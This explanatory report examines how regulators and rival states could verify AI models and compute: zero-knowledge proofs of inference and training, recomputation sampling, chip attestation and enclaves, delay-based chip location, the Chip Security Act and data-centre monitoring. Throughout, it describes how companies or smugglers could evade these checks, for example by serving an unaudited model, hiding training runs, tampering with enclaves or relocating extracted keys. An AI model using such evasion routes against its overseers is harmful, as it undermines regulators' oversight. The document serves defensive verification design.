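The nuclear comparison may also mislead for political reasons. Daley examines an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare and monitor every training run above a set size. He accepts that arms control offers useful ways to think about inspection but doubts that the strategic situation is the same. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a country believes that winning the AI race would give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to warn its rival about what it is building, and better instruments would not make it want to hold back.

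Daley also argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Records detailed enough to reassure a rival may also expose valuable secrets. As AI gets better at analysing these records, inspectors can detect more violations but also infer more of what the host wanted to hide. This gives the host a reason to release less, and the remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents of the agreement grounds to demand more access. Seismology was easier in this respect because a better seismometer outside the country could reduce the need for inspectors inside it.

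This objection is much stronger against a treaty between rivals than against domestic regulation, because a government can compel a company on its own territory to hand over records whether or not the company expects to benefit. The technical problem of telling one computation from another remains in both cases.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful about cooperation between the two countries. It draws on past cooperation and suggests combining human oversight, mathematical proofs and checks built into computing infrastructure, but acknowledges that some of these methods are much less mature than others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the US government ever takes over development of the most advanced AI, it should set up a dedicated project to build verification technology for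 possible international agreements. The test-ban talks are a good argument for starting such work early, because the negotiators in 1963 had to bargain over inspections with the seismology they had, and better instruments came too late for that treaty.

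## Proving which model ran and how it was trained

An electricity meter can show that a data centre is busy but not which program it is running. Cryptography can supply evidence about the program. The company making a claim is the **prover**, and whoever checks the claim, such as a regulator, is the **verifier**.

### Committing to a model

A **cryptographic commitment** is a short code that binds a company to a file, such as a model, without revealing the file. A common way to make one is with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length, often 64 characters. Anyone who has the file can recompute the code. Changing a single weight in the model changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

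Suppose a developer submits its hiring tool for an audit and first gives the regulator a commitment to the model, a code computed by running a hash function on the model file. The tool passes, and the regulator keeps the code with the audit report. A year later, a rejected applicant complains. An inspector visits the employer, runs the same hash function on the model file there and compares the result with the code in the report. If the codes match, the file is the audited one. If the developer has updated the model even slightly, the codes will differ, even if the new version has the old name.

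A matching file does not prove that the employer used it. The employer could keep the audited model on its server for inspectors and send applications to a different model. The regulator therefore needs evidence that links each decision to the commitment. A secure chip can provide this with little extra computing if the regulator trusts the chip. A cryptographic proof does not require that trust, but it takes far more computing.

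Such proofs often have to reveal a few of the committed numbers without revealing the rest. The prover can cut the file into pieces, hash each piece, hash the resulting codes in pairs, and continue until one code remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last code is the commitment. To reveal one piece, the prover hands it over with the neighbouring code at each level, and the verifier recomputes the last code and checks that it matches the commitment. For a file of 17 billion pieces, the prover has to supply 34 neighbouring codes, or about a kilobyte.

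### Proving an answer without showing the model

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could prove that the model with a certain commitment gave a certain application a score of 71. The verifier sees the commitment, the application and the score, but not the model's weights or any intermediate results.

The prover runs the model, records every intermediate result and rewrites the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. It then commits to the numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Provers handle these sums with **sumcheck**, a method that lets the verifier confirm a total without adding it up (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

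Take a prover who has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. One formula produces all four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*

1. The prover adds the formula's values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 8 + *x*. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they make 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 4. The prover now has to show that *g*(4, 0) and *g*(4, 1) add up to 8 + 4, or 12.
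3. The prover sends *g*(4, *y*), which is −1 + 14*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are −1 and 13, which do make 12.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 2, and gets 27. It then checks against the commitment that *g*(4, 2) really is 27.

A prover who falsely claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line in the first step, such as 8 + 4*x*. Two different straight lines cross at one point at most, so a random *x* almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The last false claim won't match the commitment. Real systems choose *x* from an enormous range of numbers (more than 10³⁷ in one recent case), so cheating is extremely unlikely to succeed by chance. The verifier's work also grows slowly, because doubling the number of terms adds only one round, and a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

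Some steps in a language model, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are not sums. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. A zero-knowledge system also masks the prover's messages with random values, because they would otherwise reveal something about the secret numbers. In practice, the prover derives the verifier's "random" choices by hashing its own earlier messages, and it cannot control the results. It can therefore write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

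Such proofs would let the regulator settle the applicant's complaint without a visit. The employer would store a proof with each decision, and the regulator would check it against the commitment in the audit report. The proofs would also stop a developer from returning the model's answer to a different application during the audit, a trick that Goyal and colleagues' probes often missed.

### What a proof costs

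Proving that a model produced an answer takes much more computing than producing the answer. AI chips work quickly because they use numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs need numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result, and these take up far more space than the model.

Proofs have quickly become easier to produce. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, still used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved answers from a model with 32 billion weights. The same month, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on a model with 400 billion (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The table adds three earlier systems from Xia and colleagues' review.

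| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 chip |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 1.5 | Ordinary server |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 1.4 | Ordinary server |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 chip |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 | One H100 chip |

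Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights per token, so zkLLM's 13-billion-weight model is a reasonable comparison. FlashProve is about 40 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer chip. FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as answering without a proof. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The commitment takes 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests.

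FlashProve is fast, but its checks are limited. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, each proof by default covers only one token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Neither setting checks the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete. These gaps matter for a chatbot, though they would matter little for a hiring tool that answers with a single "yes" or "no".

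Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so an employer that screened 10,000 applications of that length could prove every decision for $640. The proofs would fill about 1.4 terabytes, and checking them would take one processor core 53 hours. Large employers could afford this, and a regulator could check just a sample. A company running a popular chatbot could not afford to prove every answer at 40 or more times the normal computing cost.

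Both systems also change the model slightly, because proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The differences are often harmless, and Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But the proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a regulator would have to audit that version and the employer would have to use it, because the original could give a borderline applicant a different result.

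The software that makes and checks the proofs can also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that their protocol is sound, but they warn that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", which would apply to Anthropic too. A regulator would therefore want its own experts to examine the code.

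Proofs can take less computation if the verifier accepts some chance of missing a cheat. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only those along a few random paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. A single check might miss a small change, so the method works best when a regulator checks the same company many times and the company would lose a lot if caught cheating.

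### Rerunning a sample of the work

A regulator doesn't need proofs if it can run the model itself, on its own computers or on the company's premises. It repeats some of the work and compares the results, which is known as **recomputation**. The company first has to log each request with the answer, the settings and the commitment to the model. The company also sends the regulator a hash of each entry immediately, so that it cannot rewrite an entry after learning which ones the regulator will check.

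Suppose an employer logs a million hiring scores in a year, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) came from an unapproved model. The regulator picks 3,200 entries at random, asks for the records behind the hashes and reruns them. It has a 96% chance of picking at least one false entry while repeating only 0.32% of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures for a proposal in which network equipment makes the hashes. It notes that the number of checks does not depend on the size of the log, so 3,200 would also be enough for a billion scores if 0.1% of them were false.

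The log should contain raw scores as well as decisions. If it contained only yes-or-no decisions, and the unapproved model agreed with the approved one on 90% of them, only 100 of the 1,000 false entries would look wrong. The chance of catching one would drop from 96% to 27%.

To check a chatbot's replies, the regulator can feed the logged text through the model in one pass and see what the model would have chosen at every position, rather than generating each reply again word by word. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that this is often three to five times as fast.

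### Allowing for rounding

Rerunning the same computation often gives slightly different results, even when nobody has cheated, because chips round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other customers are using the service.

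A tiny difference can change one word in a language model's output, and every later word may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choices turned off, and produced 80 different outputs. A regulator that insisted on identical text would accuse many honest companies.

In their own method, the company and the verifier use the same "seed", a number that fixes all the model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the logged token's score falls below that of the verifier's top-scoring token. Rounding could easily explain a gap between 14.2 and 14.1, but probably not one between 14.2 and 11.0. The verifier limits the influence of extreme gaps and then averages over many tokens.

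The researchers set the tolerance by running the correct model on trusted equipment and measuring how large the average gap could get without cheating. They varied the type of chip and how they split the work between chips. They judged the method mainly at a false alarm rate of 1%, which means wrongly flagging one honest batch in a hundred. They then tested it on companies' likely shortcuts and mistakes, using three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights.

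With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits to save money. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest change to detect was a slight increase in the randomness of a 30-billion-weight model's word choices. The basic method could not reliably detect it when the tolerance had to cover several types of chip, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier used the same equipment as the company. A regulator could therefore require companies to declare their hardware and could keep a matching machine for reruns.

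Someone still has to decide which differences count as honest. One widely used program for running models, though working correctly, produced differences about as large as those caused by the memory compression. The researchers excluded it when setting their main tolerance, because including it would have made cheating easier to hide. A regulator checking a hiring tool would have to make a similar decision about scores near the cut-off, where a rounding difference could turn a rejection into an interview.

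A second version of the method compares the model's internal activity and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it checks only that the model could have processed the text, so a company could pass by writing a reply by hand and running the correct model over it.

### Evidence about training

Training is harder to check because it is one long calculation that may occupy thousands of chips for months. Researchers proposed an early method, "proof-of-learning", in 2021. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and records the data used between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. In 2023, Shavit proposed using such partial reruns to check whether large training runs follow the rules.

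Suppose a developer divides a training run of 10²⁶ operations into 500 intervals, and the verifier repeats 15 of them. If the developer falsified 100 intervals, the verifier has about a 97% chance of picking at least one. If the developer falsified only one, perhaps to hide some forbidden data, the chance is 3%. The reruns would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third of the EU's threshold for a high-impact model. Few regulators have computers that could repeat that much training in a reasonable time.

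Between rival states, the reruns would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A developer might also design data or code so that a partial rerun would not reveal a false record. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list testing for such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

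Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training, without revealing the developer's data or weights. The first practical system, from 2023, worked only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reran that system on a model with about 1,000 weights, and the commitment took an hour and the proof another ten minutes. A 2024 system called Kaizen handled an image model with 10 million weights but took 882 seconds for each training step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

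More recent systems prove fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. To reduce the computation, they leave the original weights fixed and train a small add-on. VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, according to Xia and colleagues, which is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds a step and can combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run. Such proofs could be practical for a short fine-tuning job, such as adapting a language model to read CVs. If the thousandfold overhead also applied to a $100 million training run, the proof would cost $100 billion.

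Even a complete proof covers only the data and starting weights the developer declares. A developer could secretly train a model on forbidden data and then use it as the starting point for a fully documented run. To rule this out, the proof has to begin from weights the verifier knows, such as random numbers generated from an agreed seed. A commitment to the data also doesn't show whether the developer obtained it lawfully.

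Because proving how a model was trained is so demanding, some researchers have turned to proving how well the finished model performs instead. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) described proofs that a secret model reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on a set of data. Liang and colleagues add a safeguard to stop the developer from adjusting its model to suit the test. The auditor chooses the measure, then the developer commits to its model, and only then does the auditor choose the test examples.

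Proving time does not depend on how long the training took, because the proof covers only the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token test text would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up the times for parts measured separately, so a complete system might take longer. For a hiring tool, the test could measure the gap in results between men and women. A New York employer could then publish that gap as a ratio, with proof that it came from a particular model's results on applicants the auditor chose. This would rule out scores made up with a random number generator.

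Such a proof does not show how the model was trained. In earlier research, further training on biomedical text cut a model's average prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who sees a drop like this can conclude that the model has learned about medicine, but cannot tell from the score whether its training data included confidential patient records or how many operations the training took.

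### Bad results and missing records

A valid proof that a model ran does not show that its effects are acceptable. If an approved hiring tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, perhaps because real applicants differ from the test group, every score can still have a valid proof. The employer could also remove some applications before the model scores them, or ignore the scores when choosing whom to interview. To find out whether women had a fair chance, the regulator needs to know who applied and who got the jobs.

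Baker and colleagues similarly point out that even robust proof that a training run stayed below a limit doesn't show whether the limit was a good proxy for danger.

A log can also be accurate but incomplete. The regulator's 3,200 reruns would not detect applications that the employer never logged. If each applicant received a code for their own entry, they could check that it was in the log and complain if it was missing. Training runs lack this check because nobody outside the company receives such a code for them.

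Scher and Thiergart describe how to look for unreported work by accounting for all the time the chips were available. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verified log accounts for 6.5 million. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the operator could have performed up to 2.5 × 10²⁴ unreported operations in the remaining 700,000 chip-hours. Over four months, this would be enough for a secret run of 10²⁵ operations.

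The operator could also hide a run by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. Rerunning a sample of those jobs would help, because the verifier could time the work. But the verifier also needs a source other than the operator's log to establish how many chips there are and how heavily they were used.

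## Chips that report what they are running and where they are

Chips could supply some of the missing evidence. Many processors already have security features that let a remote computer check which software they have loaded. A regulator could use these features to check the software on an AI company's chips, but it would have to trust the chips' manufacturer and trust that the chips can resist tampering by their owner.

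### How attestation works

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read or change anything in memory. A **secure enclave**, also called a trusted execution environment, is an area that the processor closes off from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the server's operator cannot read it. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to keep their data hidden from the company.

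An enclave can also produce evidence for outsiders:

1. During production, the manufacturer installs a secret key that should never leave the chip. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software. The resulting code is called a **measurement**.
3. A verifier elsewhere sends a random number, and the chip signs a statement containing that number and the measurement. This signed statement is an **attestation**. The random number stops the operator from sending an old one again.
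4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

The statement can include other facts, such as the hash of a model. Each score from a hiring tool could come with an attestation that links it to the application and the audited model. Signing takes a fraction of a second, so this would take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, though the regulator would have to trust the chip.

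Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already offers a limited form of attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of chips. According to Nvidia, the chip signs measurements of its own state and sends them to Nvidia's online service. The service compares them with values recorded when Nvidia built the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100.

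A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware or configuration. It does not show which model the chip is running or whether the chip is training a new one.

### Testing a model without seeing it

A developer may refuse to give an auditor its weights, and an auditor may refuse to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send their material to an enclave. The auditor would share the questions with the regulator but not with the developer.

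The developer and the auditor first check an attestation from a newly started enclave. Each then encrypts its material so that only that enclave can read it. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

When customers later use the service, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its test result. This would prevent a company from passing an audit with one model and then serving another. A customer who received a harmful reply could also give the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit was faulty.

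Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor with little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. The graphics chip in the last column ran the uncompressed model.

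| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and, by the prices in the paper's table, about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The paper gives 21.7 times for the graphics chip comparison, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expect an overhead of as little as 5 times with graphics chips that have their own enclaves.

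Even the prototype would be affordable for a small model. An audit using 2 million tokens would cost $116 and take nearly 13 days, compared with $2.40 and under three hours on the graphics chip. Model size is the bigger obstacle. The largest models need many graphics chips, and an enclave could not extend across several when Schnabl and colleagues wrote.

In principle, the auditor's program could also examine the model's internal layers, since it runs beside the model and only its overall result leaves the enclave. That would give an auditor much of the benefit of white-box access with less risk of theft. But the enclave would not stop customers from learning about the model through its replies.

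### Trust in the manufacturer

Everyone who relied on the prototype would have to trust Amazon, which designed the enclaves and owns the servers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three designs independently has a 5% chance of being broken. There is a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are broken, but about a 14% chance that at least one is, which is enough to expose the model.

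Nvidia's service depends even more on one company, because Nvidia makes the chips, defines the correct measurements and decides whether each chip passes. An American regulator might accept that dependence for a check on firmware, but a Chinese regulator would have good reason not to, since an American manufacturer could have built in a weakness that the US government knew about.

Baker and colleagues list what rival states would need before they could rely on security features inside a chip. Engineers would have to be able to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design, which is still a research problem. The security features would need open designs that outside experts had examined thoroughly, and leading manufacturers would have to adopt them. Insecure chips already in use might have to be replaced. If these conditions were met, Baker and colleagues think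 these features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method they consider.

### When the chip's owner is the one being checked

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machines broke the protections of leading secure processors. Their results make it unsafe to assume, as Schnabl and colleagues do, that encrypted memory keeps out an attacker who has such access. Schnabl and colleagues cite one of these studies, which De Meulemeester and colleagues presented at a security conference in May 2025.

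Physical tampering is a limited problem for a customer renting a computer, because the cloud company keeps strangers out of the building and would lose business if its own staff attacked customers. Compliance monitoring is often different, because the company under inspection may own the chips, keep them in its own building and have months to tamper with them undisturbed. If it defeats the protection, it may be able to sign false attestations that a verifier cannot tell from real ones.

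Once a flaw becomes known, a verifier can reject attestations from the affected firmware, because the measurement identifies the version. But the verifier still can't tell which earlier attestations were false, and new firmware may not fix a flaw in the hardware. Seals and cameras like those used in nuclear safeguards could make tampering harder to hide, though Baker and colleagues say engineers still need to design tamper-proof server enclosures.

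How much this matters depends on who might cheat. An employer that runs a hiring tool in someone else's data centre is unlikely to break into a server there to hide a biased score, so attestation would be fairly strong evidence. It would be much weaker evidence from an AI developer that has its own data centre and a lot to gain from hiding a training run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

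### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip's key can also help to establish where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal in the cable can go faster:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

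If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and both the network and the signing add delay. These delays can only make a chip seem further away, so an operator cannot use them to make a distant chip look near.

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Singapore and the American government wants to know that they have not gone to China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so even the fastest reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be there. A reply after 30 milliseconds is inconclusive, since the chip could be in China or nearby on a slow connection. The servers therefore have to be near where the chips are supposed to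 be. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another across town. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a Chinese company could rent time on a chip in Singapore over the internet.

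The timing indicates the location of whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and send the chip to Shenzhen, and the replies would still arrive on time. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it never replied. The government would then know that a chip was missing but not where it had gone, and it would need to attach a consequence to silence, as Surat's pollution market did to gaps in the data.

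Inspectors could start locating chips without any of this technology, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any are removed. Locating chips by signal delay has the advantage that nobody has to enter the building.

### Chips that meter or limit use

Enforcing a limit on training runs would require chips to keep a record of their work that their owners could not alter, because firmware and location checks do not show how much computing a chip has done. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Even with secure logging, they say, researchers do not yet know how to confirm which program produced the traces if an operator tries to disguise it. Counting operations would be easier, but the count could not distinguish one illegal run from two legal runs of half the size.

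Another proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed developing suitable devices among the work to be done.

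Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything outside. Answering users' questions needs little outside traffic, because text contains little data, but training across many groups needs far more, because the groups have to keep exchanging **gradients**, the corrections to the model's weights.

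Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte a second. At 4 bytes per token, 100,000 tokens of text a second would use less than half of it. The gradients for a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes, and sending them once would take more than two days. A training run with 10,000 such exchanges would take 63 years. But if better methods reduced the data a thousandfold, the exchanges would take only 23 days. Researchers are steadily improving training over slow connections, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and at some point it would interfere with ordinary use. Loading a new model of the same size would also take more than two days, unless inspectors supervised a faster transfer.

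| Purpose | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a chip's firmware is genuine | Nvidia's daily check on its newer chips | A check that does not rely on Nvidia |
| Audit a confidential model | A prototype with a small model | Enclaves for the largest models that can resist the chip's owner |
| Locate a chip | Demonstrations and Nvidia's software | Keys that the owner cannot extract |
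| Show what a training run consisted of | Designs on paper | Tested methods and, probably, new chips |
| Prevent large training runs | Detailed proposals, some using existing parts | Working devices that experts have tried to defeat |

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American lawmakers have concentrated on location because they want to stop smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the restrictions, has very few resources for tracking chips through a long supply chain, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening, according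 to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted chips that reported their location and could not start up without a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored later that month, included only the location requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By 9 December it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress was on track to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

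The Act may not require chips to report anything. The security mechanisms in the committee's version could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A legal attestation here is a declaration signed by a company, not by a key in a chip. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would let an American company certify that all its chips were accounted for if it kept them under continuous and secure control. If the final rules keep these options, an exporter could comply by filing the kind of paperwork that location checks were supposed to improve on. The 2025 draft would also require licence holders to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

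Nvidia plans to make its monitoring software mandatory for some customers. In December 2025 it presented what became Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool for detecting faults and wasted power. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, if they are outside the United States, but it gave no start date. The software now covers more than 100,000 chips and uses operating data and signal delay to assess their location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites. The requirement should help to catch neoclouds that resell their chips, but smugglers who buy through other kinds of companies would not have to install the software.

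### The industry's objections

Nvidia's best-known objection is that governments should not put back doors, kill switches or spyware in chips. A secret way in that lets officials shut down a smuggler's computers could let criminals or foreign spies shut down a hospital's just as easily. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids these features, but the 2025 draft says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a location tracker built into the hardware. The department might still try to require them under other legal powers. But a location check doesn't need the ability to switch anything off, and Nvidia's own program can read a chip's state without changing it. The program's code is public, so customers can inspect what it collects.

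The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Foster says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible, but checks that could withstand a determined smuggler remain unproven.

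The full cost is unclear because the official estimate covers only part of it. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of ten more staff, costing $12 million through 2031. It expects the new duties to cost companies less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only companies that would have to supply information without needing an export licence. It excludes the cost of securing licensed chips, because federal rules do not count licence conditions as mandates.

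Chipmakers could also lose sales if foreign customers bought untracked chips from competitors. The 2025 draft would require the Commerce Department to assess foreign competition every year and let it waive the requirements in some circumstances. It also raises the possibility of faster licensing for chips with better security. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and manufacturers could sell more.

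Privacy depends on what the software sends. Signal delay reveals only a rough location, which is little more than the exporter already had to declare. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, temperature and how heavily each chip is being used. Nvidia, or anyone who broke into its service, could learn a good deal about a customer's business from this data. Enforcing a law against smuggling requires only each chip's location and identity. A regulator enforcing a limit on training runs would want the other data too, and would need sensors outside the chips if it did not trust the chips' own reports.

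## Measuring data centres from outside

A regulator that doesn't trust the chips' own reports can attach its own instruments to a data centre. Engineers can design these instruments purely for security, whereas an AI chip also has to be fast. They can also add some of them to chips already in use. But the evidence is indirect, because the instruments record the data passing along a cable or the electricity a chip draws, and the regulator has to work out from this what the chip was doing.

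### Two questions and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking whether declared work is what the operator claims and detecting any large-scale computing the operator has not declared, either in a known data centre or at a hidden site. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months, so their plans might not catch smaller projects.

They propose six layers of checks. Each layer should answer both questions by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

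| Layer | Is the declared work accurate? | Is there undeclared computing? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of what they ran | Chips refuse to run work that nobody has approved |
| Recorders on network cables | Compare the recorded data with the declared work | Look for data that the declared work does not explain; lock servers against unapproved work |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Rerun samples of the declared work on trusted chips | Look for unexplained power or time; trace chips from factory to scrapyard |
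| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | Staff report hidden work or sites |
| Interviews with staff | Compare different people's accounts | Ask about other projects and sites |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal false declarations | The same sources reveal hidden work or sites |

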